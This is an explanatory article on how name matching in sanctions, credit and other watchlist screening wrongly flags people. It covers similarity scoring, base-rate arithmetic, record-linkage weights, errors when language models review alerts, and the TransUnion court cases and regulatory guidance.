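# Name-based misclassification when AI triages people and places for action

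## How a name becomes a flag, and a flag becomes an action

Name-based misclassification is mistaking a person, organisation or place for something else because of its name. It happens mostly in triage, the sorting of many people, messages or places by whether they get further attention or action. Banks triage customers and payments, border agencies triage travellers, online platforms triage posts, and armed forces triage possible targets. There are too many cases for people to review each one, so software makes a first pass, often starting with a name. It compares that name with a watchlist, which is any list of people, organisations or things to look for.

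The process is easiest to see in sanctions screening, because governments publish both the lists and advice on how to check them. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main lists of people and firms that banks must not serve. The other fields use steps similar to a bank's, but with different lists and different consequences for a match.

### Three ways a name misleads

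A lexical false positive is a wrong flag raised because a name or word matches or resembles a search term. The simplest case is the namesake, a different person or thing with the same name as a listed one. In *The Other Sean Byrne Doesn't Exist*, Byrne (2026) describes Apple mistaking him for the Sean Byrne on a US export-control list. A near-name differs slightly in spelling from the listed name. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper by Allen and Hatfield (2025), pairs the listed Mellat Insurance Company with a made-up "Mellot Insurance Corp." A false positive can also come from reading a word in a name literally, as when someone mistakes a park called Police Park for a police site.

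These errors need different fixes. Telling namesakes apart takes another fact, such as a date of birth, because their names are spelled the same. For names that are only similar, a closer look at the name may be enough. With Police Park, it helps to know what is at the site, and checking the spelling makes no difference.

Some similar-looking mistakes have causes other than the name. An old map may still label a school as the barracks it used to be, and face-recognition software may match a traveller's photograph to a stranger's. Renaming the school or the traveller would not change either result. As a rough test, an error is lexical if the flag would disappear under a different name with everything else the same.

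### From list entry to candidate

Suppose Mellot Insurance Corp. applies for a bank account. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, advises screening customers at the start of the relationship and again at intervals. Banks also commonly screen cross-border payments before the money moves. The guidance defines screening as comparing one string of text with another.

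Screening compares a name with a list entry. OFAC entries can hold former names and aliases, nationalities, passport and tax numbers, a place and date of birth, company registration numbers, and addresses. The facts other than names are secondary identifiers, which a bank needs to tell namesakes apart but does not always have. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem*, an essay from a project that publishes an open database of sanctions targets, points out that a screener may have only a name and perhaps a country.

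Searching for the exact listed spelling would miss many listed people, since names have no single correct form. Arabic script leaves many vowels unwritten, so transliterating a name into another script yields several spellings. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) gives the example of the name Abd al-Rahman, which may appear in a Turkish bank's records as Abdurrahman. Screening systems therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are so that spelling variants still match, but this also matches people who are not listed. Nicknames and other vague aliases match so many of them that the Wolfsberg Group, which gives the example "Ahmed the Tall", does not expect banks to screen for such aliases.

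Scoring every customer in detail against every entry takes time, so a system may first run a quick search for candidates. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the manual for its software, describes this search as deliberately broad. Breadth is useful here because an entry the search misses never gets a score. The software then scores the candidates and by default returns no more than five. For Mellot Insurance Corp., Mellat Insurance Company would almost certainly be one of them.

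### The similarity score

The simplest score comes from edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Mellat becomes Mellot with one substitution. Dividing by the length of the longer string and subtracting from one puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer string) = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83

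Turning the full listed name, Mellat Insurance Company, into that of an unrelated company, Mellot Insurance Corp., takes 5 edits. The longer name has 24 characters, so the similarity is 0.79. Allen and Hatfield also give a legitimate variant of the listed name, Mellat Ins. Co., which takes 11 edits and has a similarity of 0.54, so the unrelated company scores higher. Spelling out abbreviations before the comparison fixes this case, and Allen and Hatfield wrote 17 such replacement rules for company names. They warn that these rules introduce their own errors ("St." can mean street or saint) and that people's names contain less for them to replace.

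Other formulas allow for different kinds of variation between names. Jaro-Winkler counts the letters that two strings share in roughly the same positions and gives extra credit for a shared beginning. With the usual settings, Mellat and Mellot score 0.93. Token-set comparison splits names into words, separates out the words they share and keeps the best of several edit-distance scores. It ignores word order, and a customer with a middle name gets a perfect score against an otherwise identical entry without one. Phonetic methods compare how names sound. Soundex, the best known, reduces a name to its first letter and a code for the consonants that follow, so Mellat and Mellot both become M430.

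Embedding comparison instead uses a machine-learning model to turn each name into a vector, a long row of numbers. Software then measures the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Related names can have similar vectors even in different scripts, so a name in Latin letters can match an entry in Cyrillic.

In practice, systems combine these methods. The Treasury's free search tool for its lists uses Soundex, Jaro-Winkler and another algorithm that the agency added in January 2021, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021). The tool applies fuzzy matching only to the name field, as OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains.

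### Threshold, alert, disposition, action

A score becomes a flag when it reaches a threshold. In OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a setting of 100 returns only exact matches, and lower settings return more names. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a value and left the choice to the user. OpenSanctions uses 0.7 by default and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for users who can tolerate few false alarms, while Thomson Reuters, which sells screening software, reports that most of its customers choose 80%. These thresholds mean little without the formula that produces the scores. At 0.85, the single word Mellot would trigger an alert under Jaro-Winkler but not under edit distance.

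Banks have a reason to set a low threshold for flagging names. They are strictly liable for sanctions breaches, so they can be penalized for serving a listed party by accident. A false alarm takes staff time and delays a customer, which harms the bank less than a penalty would, though the harm to the customer is not always small.

When the automatic comparison finds a possible match, it raises an alert. The Wolfsberg Group stresses that an alert does not by itself indicate sanctions risk, and OFAC tells firms that many potential matches are false positives. Someone therefore has to decide whether to close the alert as false or escalate it, a decision called the disposition. Usually a level-1 analyst reviews the alert first and sends doubtful cases to a level-2 investigator. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) calls human intervention "critical" at this stage.

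Under OFAC's method, analysts compare everything in the entry with everything the bank knows, checking whether only the surname matches and whether the date of birth, identification number or address differs. The written policy in Huyut's experiment is stricter, and lets an analyst close an alert only if the date of birth conflicts with every date on the entry or the name is really a different name. Transliterations and changes of word order count as the same name. A swapped day and month does not count as a conflict, and a difference in nationality is not enough on its own to close an alert.

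The analyst would check Mellot Insurance Corp.'s registration number and address. If Mellot turns out to be a different company from the one its name matched, the analyst closes the alert and the bank opens the account. The bank may also add Mellot to a list of cleared customers so that the same alert does not come back. If the bank doesn't have these details, it has to ask for documents while the applicant waits.

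If the match holds, the bank checks whether a licence or exemption covers the transaction, under steps that OFAC updated in September 2026. If none does, the bank freezes any property in which a blocked party has an interest, or rejects the transaction if the rules forbid it but no blocked party is involved. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) give the example of a customer who asks a bank to wire money to a blocked party. The bank should freeze the money and notify OFAC within 10 business days. OFAC will not confirm whether a potential match is true, so the bank must decide. In other fields, the final action may be a refusal to let someone board, a deleted post or a strike, and the decision about whether the match is true may be hurried or never made.

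### Where a language model can sit

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can be used at several points in this chain, including to produce the similarity score in place of a formula. Allen and Hatfield gave models two company names or two addresses, with a few worked examples, and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. Because the models ran far more slowly than the formulas, Allen and Hatfield also built a cascade. Identical strings get 100. Pairs with a conventional fuzzy score below 45 get 0, those above 98 get 100, and the rest go to the model.

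A model can also do the level-1 analyst's job. In Huyut's pipeline, a token-set score of at least 85 or a close enough embedding match raises the alert. The model then receives the policy, the customer's name, date of birth and nationality, and the full list entry. It returns assessments of the name and date of birth, a decision, and a reason. The software treats any reply it cannot read as an escalation. Other projects Huyut cites use models to look for bad press about customers or draft reports of suspicious activity. In those projects a person can still make the decision, but from material that a model has selected and worded.

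The consequences of a mistake depend on where the model sits in the process. If it wrongly closes an alert, nobody looks at it again unless the bank samples closed alerts for review. A misleading summary at least goes to a reader who might notice the error.

A language model's score also works differently from every score above. Edit distance counts the change from "Insurance" to "Ins." as several edits. A model's training text contains the abbreviation many times, and Allen and Hatfield add that models appear to have learned the basic street layout of many large cities. A model can therefore ignore a large difference that means nothing and give weight to a small one that matters. In Allen and Hatfield's tests, the models' scores mostly fell near 0 or near 100, so moving the threshold changed little. But a system that uses the meaning of words can get the meaning wrong, as in the Police Park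 error. Nobody can recompute its score by hand, either, and OpenSanctions has put traditional methods first because financial institutions must be able to explain and audit what their systems do.

### Counting the errors

Screening can wrongly flag an innocent party (a false positive) or miss a listed one (a false negative). The measures below differ mainly in their denominators. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five of a bank's customers are on a list. The software raises 204 alerts, each about a different customer, of which 4 concern listed customers and 200 concern innocent ones. Analysts then close 180 of the 200 false alerts and, by mistake, one of the 4 true ones.

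| Measure | Definition | After the alerts | After disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are true matches | 4 of 204, 2% | 3 of 23, 13% |
| Recall | share of true matches that the system flags | 4 of 5, 80% | 3 of 5, 60% |
| Pass-through rate | share of false alerts that the next stage fails to close | – | 20 of 200, 10% |
| Miss rate of the stage | share of true matches that the stage wrongly closes or never flags | 1 of 5, 20% | 1 of 4, 25% |

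The disposition step has good precision, but it missed a quarter of the listed customers who reached it. That miss rate excludes the fifth customer, whom the software never flagged. Huyut also counts misses only among listed people whose own entry raised an alert, and reports losses in the earlier search separately. The "FP" column in that study gives the pass-through rate, which is very different in scale from the share of all customers wrongly flagged.

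Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of true matches among everyone screened. Half of the pairs in Allen and Hatfield's test were true matches by design. No bank has that share among its customers, so a precision figure from such a test does not apply to screening them.

Evidence about these errors comes from court records, official audits, experiments and press reports. Court records show in detail what a wrong match did to particular people, and litigation sometimes forces a company to disclose how many others it affected, but these records omit cases that nobody brought to court. An official audit can count errors across a whole system if the agency kept track of them. Experiments are the best way to compare a language model with a formula, because the researcher knows the right answer for every pair of names and can measure both false alarms and misses. However, they often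 use synthetic names. Press reports can show that an AI misreading led to action, but they seldom establish how often this happens or whether the name caused it.

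## Why most name alerts are false: the arithmetic

Few of the people a bank screens are on a watchlist. Even if the software wrongly flags only a small share of everyone else, those false alerts far outnumber the listed people it could find. Most alerts are therefore false even when the software works as intended.

### The base rate

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are on a watchlist (the numbers are invented). Its name matcher flags 99% of the listed customers and 2% of the rest. That makes 99 true alerts and 19,998 false ones, so precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 99 ÷ 20,097, or about 0.5%.

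If a language model reviews every alert with a pass-through rate of 5% and a miss rate of 2%, it closes all but about 1,000 of the false alerts and wrongly closes 2 of the true ones, leaving 97 true alerts. Precision rises to 97 ÷ 1,097, or about 9%, and analysts have 19,000 fewer alerts to read. But if the bank froze accounts on the model's decision alone, it would freeze the accounts of about ten innocent customers for every listed customer.

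Even after the model removes 95% of the false alerts, most of the remaining flags are false. Before screening, the odds that a customer is listed are about 1 to 10,000. An alert multiplies those odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.02 = 49.5, because the matcher flags 99% of listed customers and 2% of unlisted ones. The model's decision to keep the alert open multiplies them by another 0.98 ÷ 0.05 = 19.6, because it keeps open 98% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. Together the two steps raise the odds about 970-fold, to roughly 1 to 10. For half of the remaining flags to be true, the model could keep open only about 0.5% of the false alerts, a tenth of the share it keeps open here.

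The same matcher and the same model give very different results at other base rates:

| Listed people among 1,000,000 screened | Precision of the alerts | Precision after the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 49% |
| 500,000 | 98% | 99.9% |

The last row has the same balance as Allen and Hatfield's test pairs. A vendor could truthfully report 98% precision from such a test, even though 199 out of 200 alerts from the same software would be wrong at this bank.

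A long list can produce a false-alert rate of 2% even when the chance of error for each entry is tiny. If the list has 20,000 entries, and an innocent customer has a one-in-a-million chance of resembling any given entry, the chance of resembling at least one is about 2%. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, calculates a similar effect for systems that count suspicious attributes, such as places visited or payments made. Suppose an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each of 1,000 attributes. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the chance of matching any 15 or more is about 1 in 4,400, enough for 226 false alerts in a city of a million. The same effect magnifies small differences between groups. By Pollanen's formula, people with a 0.6% chance of matching each attribute would get about 1,400 false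 alerts per million, six times as many, although their chance of each match is only a fifth higher.

### When the name and the date of birth both agree

A date of birth separates most namesakes, though fewer than one might expect. Suppose 1,000 people have the same full name. They form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. If their dates of birth are spread evenly over 60 years, there are about 21,900 possible dates, and each pair has a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing one. About 23 pairs will have the same name and date of birth.

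The political scientist Michael McDonald and the legal scholar Justin Levitt made this argument in *Seeing Double Voting* (2008), which extends the birthday problem, the result that even a fairly small group probably includes two people with the same birthday. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) describes how McDonald and Levitt applied it to New Jersey's records of the 2004 election. They found 884 pairs of votes with the same first name, last name and date of birth, simulated how many such pairs chance would produce, and estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice. The remaining 400 to 600 or so pairs would be coincidences.

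Even that was probably too few coincidences, because the simulation spread birthdays evenly over each year. The chance that two people share a birthday is the sum of p² over all the days of the year, where p is the share of people born on a given day. That sum is smallest when every day is equally common, but real birthdays cluster. Goel and colleagues found that American voters were born more often on weekdays and in autumn, that women called June were often born in June, and that many Josefinas were born on 19 March, the name's feast day. Clerks add to the clustering when they enter the first of the month for an unknown date. About 14% of the vote records from 2012 had a first-of-the-month birthday, when about 3% would be normal. That excess alone would raise the 23 pairs in the example to about 31.

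After allowing for some birthdays being more common than others, Goel and colleagues estimated that 97% of the pairs of votes cast in 2012 under the same name and date of birth came from two different people. Double voting is rare, so here too most matches are false, even though a shared name and date of birth looks like strong evidence.

Screening against a watchlist involves fewer comparisons than searching a voter file for duplicates. *The Birthday Problem and the Birthday Person Problem* (2026) distinguishes the chance that any two people in a group share a birthday from the much smaller chance that someone shares one chosen person's birthday. If one listed person has 1,000 namesakes among a bank's customers, the expected number with the same full date of birth is 1,000 ÷ 21,900, or about 0.05. For 100 entries with equally common names, the expected number is four or five.

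The chance that a match is false also depends on how likely the listed person is to be a customer. In the example above, 100 of the 20,000 listed people, or 1 in 200, are customers of the bank. For an entry with 1,000 namesakes, the bank should expect 0.005 true matches on name and date of birth, and 0.05 false ones. About nine in ten customers who match such an entry on both are not the listed person.

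If the entry gives only a year of birth, about 17 of the 1,000 namesakes will match it. Many names are this common. Pettigrew, in *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations*, counted 4,333 combinations of first and last name that at least 1,000 registered US voters share. There were 12,553 voters called Maria Rodriguez, and every one born between 1918 and 1999 had a namesake born in the same year. Pettigrew adds that no two of them shared a full date of birth. A complete list should contain more than 2,000 such pairs by chance alone, so they had probably dropped out of the data at an earlier stage.

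### Weighing a name by its rarity

Sharing a rare name is better evidence of identity than sharing a common one. In 1969 Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, gave this idea the mathematical form that much record-matching software still uses. Both worked at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, which needed to find the same person in two large files. Their method compares two probabilities for each item in a record:

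- m is the probability that two records agree on the item if they belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people change their names and clerks make mistakes.
- u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different people. For a particular surname, this is roughly the share of the population that has it.

The weight of an agreement is log₂(m/u), in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the records belong to one person. With m = 0.95, agreement on a surname shared by 1 person in 100 adds log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.01) = 6.6 bits, while agreement on one shared by 1 in 100,000 adds 16.5. *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, the Arizona Department of Health Services' guide to record-matching software, gives the weight of a disagreement as log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)). For a date of birth with the same m, that is −4.3 bits. A conflicting date cuts the odds to a twentieth of what they were but does not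 rule out a match, since either record may contain a mistake.

To turn weights into a probability, the software also needs a starting probability that any two records match. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a page in the documentation for Splink, the UK Ministry of Justice's free matching program, calls this λ. It is the base rate, now counted over pairs of records. The bank's 1,000,000 customers and 20,000 list entries make 20 billion pairs, of which 100 are true matches, so the odds start at 1 in 200 million, or −27.6 bits.

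| | Surname that 1 in 100 people have | Surname that 1 in 100,000 people have |
|---|---|---|
| Before any comparison | −27.6 bits | −27.6 bits |
| Surname agrees | +6.6 | +16.5 |
| Date of birth agrees | +14.3 | +14.3 |
| Chance of a true match | about 1% | about 90% |

A plain similarity score does not distinguish these two cases. Edit distance and Jaro-Winkler compare only the two strings, so a perfect match scores 1 whether ten customers have the name or ten thousand. Raising the threshold does not help, because exact namesakes pass any threshold the bank could choose. The false-alert rate of 2% is an average across customers with very different rates. A customer whose name equals a listed one triggers an alert at every screening, while a customer with an unusual name may never trigger one. False alerts are concentrated because, as *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*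 (2019) notes, family names follow a power law, in which a few names are far more common than the rest.

The basic model uses one average u for all surnames, which has the same fault as a similarity score, so software that uses frequency weights must adjust u name by name. Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, tested such an adjustment at the US Census Bureau on two Los Angeles files of 20,000 records each. The program accepted 13,136 pairs as matches, up from 12,455, mostly because pairs with rare names no longer needed review. Winkler did not know which pairs were true matches, so the test shows that reviewers had less work, but not whether accuracy improved. On a second pair of files, from St Louis, with much missing or inaccurate data, neither the basic nor the adjusted version performed well.

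Adding up the weights also assumes that accidental agreements are independent. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* gives the counterexample of Mohammed Khan, a fairly common full name although neither part is especially frequent. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a certain first name and 1 in 1,000 a certain surname. If the two were independent, one person in a million would have both. If a tenth of the people with that surname also have the first name, the true figure is 1 in 10,000, and the software overstates the evidence by 6.6 bits, or a factor of 100. Fellegi and Sunter warned that without independence the weights lose their meaning as probabilities. They still expected the matching to work if the files contained enough identifying information, but a watchlist entry with only a name and a country contains too little.

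Very rare spellings cause the opposite problem. Two records with the misspelling "Siohban" would get a huge match weight, although both probably belong to people called Siobhan. Splink therefore lets users set a floor on u. An unusual transliteration of a common Arabic name could inflate the weight in the same way.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule accepts pairs above an upper cutoff, rejects pairs below a lower one, and sends those in between to a clerk. They also proved that, for any false-link and missed-link rates the user chooses, no other rule sends fewer pairs to the clerk. But the false-link rate is a share of the false pairs only, and the missed-link rate is a share of the true pairs only. The proof doesn't use the base rate, so a matcher can stay within both limits while nearly all the links it makes are false.

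### When two checks fail on the same names

It is tempting to combine two checks by multiplying their error rates. If the matcher wrongly flags 2% of innocent customers and the model wrongly confirms 5%, the product is 0.1%, which gives the 1,000 false flags in the first example. The correct formula has a condition in it:

P(both wrong) = P(matcher wrong) × P(model wrong, given that the matcher is wrong)

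The 5% must therefore be measured on alerts that the matcher actually raised. Testing the model on random pairs of names would give a much lower rate, because random names seldom look alike. The matcher removes those easy pairs and leaves the namesakes and near-names, which are the hardest cases for a model that relies on names.

Errors concentrate among the alerts too. Suppose 2,000 of the 19,998 false alerts concern exact namesakes for whom the bank has no usable date of birth. The model passes 41% of these and 1% of the rest, or 820 + 180 = 1,000, so its overall pass-through rate is still 5%. The bank then adds a second model with the same rates to review the alerts the first one passed. About 338 false flags remain, nearly all of them for exact namesakes, and precision is 22%. Multiplying the two overall 5% rates would have given 50 false flags and 66% precision. Even the figure of 338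 assumes that the two models err independently within each group. If they made identical mistakes, the second would remove no false flags.

Studies of other tasks suggest that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

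Neither study tested names. Agreement on wrong answers is also a less useful measure here, because an alert is either true or false, so two models that are both wrong about it always agree. How often they are wrong about the same alert matters more, and the failed majority vote is closer evidence of that. A second check that uses new facts, such as a passport number, may share few errors with the first, but a second model reading the same two names adds little information.

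A listed customer stays flagged only if the matcher flags them and the model keeps the alert open, so recall in the first example falls to 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%. Each further stage that can close alerts lowers recall again.

### The rates themselves

Theory shows how these rates combine but not what their values are. The false-alert rate depends on the list, the threshold and the customers' names, and a bank can measure it once analysts have resolved the alerts. Name frequencies have to come from the population being screened, because a surname that is rare in a national census may be common among one bank's customers. To estimate m, a bank needs pairs known to be true matches, and it may have few of them.

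The base rate is the hardest number to find. No count includes the listed customers whom the system missed, so a bank that has found 97 cannot tell from that number whether it has 100 or 200. Statistical models can estimate the number of true pairs from the files themselves, but Goel and colleagues cited evidence that these models become less accurate as the share of true pairs falls, and doubted they would work for double voting, where that share was below 1%. A language model's pass-through and miss rates have to be measured in trials on alerts with known answers, such as Huyut's, and apply only to similar alerts.

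## Sanctions and credit screening: court records and official figures

The examples above assumed a false-alert rate of 2%. Companies seldom publish their real rates, but two lawsuits over a sanctions alert that TransUnion sold to lenders made some figures public. TransUnion is one of the three largest US credit-reporting companies. The court records also show in detail how matching on name alone affected the people who were flagged.

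### How TransUnion matched names

US lenders usually buy a credit report on an applicant before making a loan. From 2002 TransUnion offered an add-on, OFAC Advisor, which printed an alert if the applicant's name matched one on OFAC's sanctions list. Chief Judge McKee (2010) described the process in *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC*. TransUnion used the addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers it held to match other information to the right consumer, but for the sanctions check it sent only a name to an outside company, Accuity, whose software searched the list. TransUnion then put the result on the report without comparing any other details.

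TransUnion explained that a name was the only item every list entry included, since some lack a birth date or an address. That is a reason to alert on a name when the entry gives nothing else, but not to ignore a birth date when the entry gives one. TransUnion relied on names alone only for sanctions. For tax liens and bankruptcies, it used at least one other identifier, as Judge Murguia (2020) pointed out in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC*.

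### Sandra Cortez, 2005

In March 2005 Sandra Cortez, who was born in Chicago in 1944, went to buy a car in Colorado. The report that TransUnion sent the dealership carried eight alerts with details of Sandra Cortes Quintero, a woman on the Treasury's sanctions list. According to Byrne, the listed woman was born 27 years after Cortez. The finance manager had never seen such an alert. He looked up the list, intending to compare birth dates if he found the name, and asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad. Staff told her they would have to call the FBI. She had arrived at about 1 pm, and at 5 pm the dealership still had her car keys and her down payment. That evening it decided she was "probably" not the listed woman, and she got the car.

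Correcting the report took far longer. Cortez had checked her own credit report before going to the dealership and seen no alert, because TransUnion left the alerts out of the copies it gave to consumers. When she complained, its staff told her her report had no alerts. She sent them the dealership's copy. TransUnion first answered that it could not tell what she wanted, and later that the disputed information did not appear on her report. A new report that the dealership printed in June still showed the alerts. A year after that, a landlord saw them too, although he rented her the apartment. McKee found that TransUnion had a policy of never reinvestigating a disputed sanctions alert.

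By the time of the trial, TransUnion had blocked alerts for anyone named Sandra Cortez. This solved her problem, but it also meant that a woman on the sanctions list who applied for credit under that spelling would not have raised an alert. The jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for the harm and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000, and the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld the reduced award in August 2010.

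### Sergio Ramirez, 2011

Two months later, OFAC officials wrote to TransUnion that they were still hearing from people harmed by false alerts, and objected that the product lacked "rudimentary checks to avoid false positive reporting". TransUnion changed the wording of its alerts from "match" to "potential match" and began requiring first and last names to match exactly, but it still did not compare birth dates.

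In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went with his wife and father-in-law to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The couple chose a car, agreed on terms and applied for credit together. The salesman then told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". The credit report named two listed men as his matches:

| | Name | Born |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Sergio L. Ramirez | 1976 |
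| First listed man | Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre | 22 November 1951 |
| Second listed man | Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera | 14 January, in the 1960s |

The names match only if the software ignores everything except "Sergio" and "Ramirez". Comparing birth years would have ruled out both men, and all three birth years were on the salesman's report. TransUnion's standard contract, which McKee had quoted in the earlier case, forbade lenders to turn anyone away solely because of an alert. In effect, the contract left a car salesman to do the work of a bank's level-1 analyst, and he refused to check further. The dealership sold the car to Ramirez's wife instead.

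Ramirez called the Treasury, which sent him to TransUnion, where staff repeatedly told him that his report had no alert. He asked for a copy, and it showed no alert. A separate letter said that TransUnion considered his name a potential match but did not explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday abroad, consulted a lawyer and wrote to TransUnion, which then removed the alert.

### How many people the alerts reached

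Between January and July 2011, TransUnion sent the same letter to 8,184 other people, and Ramirez sued on behalf of all 8,185. That figure, now the usual measure of the case, covers only people who had an alert and asked for their own credit report in those seven months. It excludes anyone who lost a loan because of an alert but never asked for a report. Before 2011, TransUnion did not tell consumers about the alerts even if they asked for their reports.

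Potential lenders requested reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people (23%) during the same period. TransUnion sent no reports on the other 6,332 to third parties in those months, though it may have sent alerts about some of them at another time.

Murguia also reports that requiring exact names cut TransUnion's false positives from about 5% to about 0.5%. Murguia does not specify what these are percentages of, but they cannot be shares of the alerts. TransUnion could not confirm that any alert it had sold was correct, so the false share of alerts would be far higher. The percentages make sense as shares of the consumers whose names the software searched. In that case, a million loan applications would have produced about 50,000 false alerts under the old settings and 5,000 under the new ones.

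The change removed nine in ten false alerts, but not the one on Ramirez. It also lowered recall, because the old software matched "Cortez" with "Cortes" and the new settings would not.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

A jury awarded each member of the class about $7,300, or $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). TransUnion appealed again, and in June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four.

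The Court had to decide who had standing to sue in federal court, which requires having suffered a real injury. According to the Court's official summary, which the law firm Severson reprints, the 1,853 people whose reports went to lenders had standing. A false report that reaches a third party resembles defamation, which courts have long treated as an injury. For the other 6,332, the error had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court compared this to a defamatory letter that nobody sends, and held that the mere risk of someone seeing the alert later could not support a claim for damages. The class also lost its two claims about the confusing letters because it had not shown that their format caused any harm. SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* lists Justice Thomas and the Court's three liberal justices as the dissenters.

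TransUnion's lawyer, Paul Clement, opened the Supreme Court hearing by arguing against paying many class members because they would first learn of their injury when a cheque arrived in the post. That lack of awareness is also a reason to expect few complaints, since people do not contest an alert they have never heard of or an unexplained refusal.

The ruling limits who can sue, but it did not approve matching by name alone. In practice, it also narrows the evidence that future cases can produce. A class seeking damages must now exclude people whose alerts never reached a lender. *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025) reports that the Fourth Circuit later went further, holding that a person flagged in a rental application must show that someone both read and understood the alert.

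### Is name-only matching legal?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit-reporting companies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". TransUnion had decided that the Act did not apply to its sanctions alerts, partly because Accuity stored the data. The Third Circuit rejected this position in the Cortez case and held that a jury could reasonably expect the company to compare birth dates.

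In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, made this its general position. Its *Advisory Opinion on Name-Only Matching* concluded that a company is not using reasonable procedures if it matches records to people by first and last name alone, whether the names are identical or only similar. The opinion covered all information in a consumer report, including sanctions alerts.

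The bureau withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (CFPB, 2025). In the notice, the bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", as quoted in Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). Most of the bureau's guidance was still rescinded or withdrawn according to a survey of credit-reporting law that Hudson Cook (2026) published in June 2026.

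The withdrawal did not change the Act, which the opinion only interpreted. Credit-reporting companies must still use reasonable procedures, and the Cortez ruling still binds federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Courts elsewhere may follow it but do not have to. A person whose report reached a lender with a false alert can therefore still sue, but can no longer rely on the regulator's opinion. It is less clear whether companies have stopped matching people by name alone. National Law Review described a 2020 lawsuit alleging that TransUnion was still comparing only first and last names.

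### The steps OFAC recommends

The Act applies to companies that sell reports about consumers. For a bank or other business that screens its own customers, the main US guidance is OFAC's. OFAC revised it on 9 September 2026 and now recommends six steps:

1. Find out which list the alert refers to. If another agency keeps that list, ask that agency.
2. Check whether the alert concerns a listed name, or a country or government under wider sanctions. Alerts of the second kind may need a supervisor or the compliance department.
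3. Compare the customer's details with the list entry. For a well-known person, photographs may help. If the firm can reasonably conclude that the match is false, it may go ahead.
4. If several details match and nothing rules the match out, decide whether it is valid and look for a licence or exemption.
5. If there is none, freeze the property or reject the transaction.
6. Report what the firm froze or rejected, and keep a record of how it reached the decision.

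Under the previous version's rules, a match was not valid, and the alert could be closed, if a person's name matched that of a ship or a company, or if only one part of the name matched, such as the surname. The new version treats these as points to consider, which gives firms more freedom to clear a customer. The previous version also told firms to call OFAC's hotline when they found several similarities, but OFAC now declines to confirm matches or false positives.

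Ramirez's first and last names matched, so under either version it would have taken a comparison of birth dates to clear him. The old rule on partial names would have been enough in a case described in an article on the website of CAIR, an American Muslim civil-rights group. A couple in Roseville tried to buy a treadmill on credit, and a Wells Fargo representative said they would have to wait 72 hours for an investigation. The husband, whose first name was Hussein, was a US citizen who had lived in the country for more than 30 years.

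One word in the customer's own name delayed that purchase. Words other than a customer's name can also raise alerts. OpenSanctions gives "ISIS" as an example of a vague term that often does so, but does not describe a particular payment that it stopped. Isis is also a woman's name and the name of a goddess and a stretch of the Thames.

### An entry with nothing to compare

Comparing birth dates works only if the list entry includes a birth date. In 2026 Apple refused Byrne access to App Store Connect, the service developers use to publish apps. Apple told him that his information "fully matches one or more restricted parties". It already had his passport. Byrne then sent his driver's licence and full name, Sean Joseph Byrne, and said he had never lived at the address on the list. Apple had not replied when he published his account on 14 August.

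The list entry for Sean Byrne gives an address in County Sligo, Ireland, but no date of birth, passport number or middle name. The US Commerce Department added him to its export-control list in July 2009, when prosecutors charged him with helping an Irish company, Mac Aviation, to send aircraft parts to Iran. He seems never to have existed. A father and son ran Mac Aviation from a cottage. According to a Sunday Times report that Byrne quotes, they signed papers with invented names to make the company look larger. In 2010 prosecutors replaced the indictment with one that no longer charged Sean Byrne and described the name as an alias more than fifteen times, but the entry stayed on the list.

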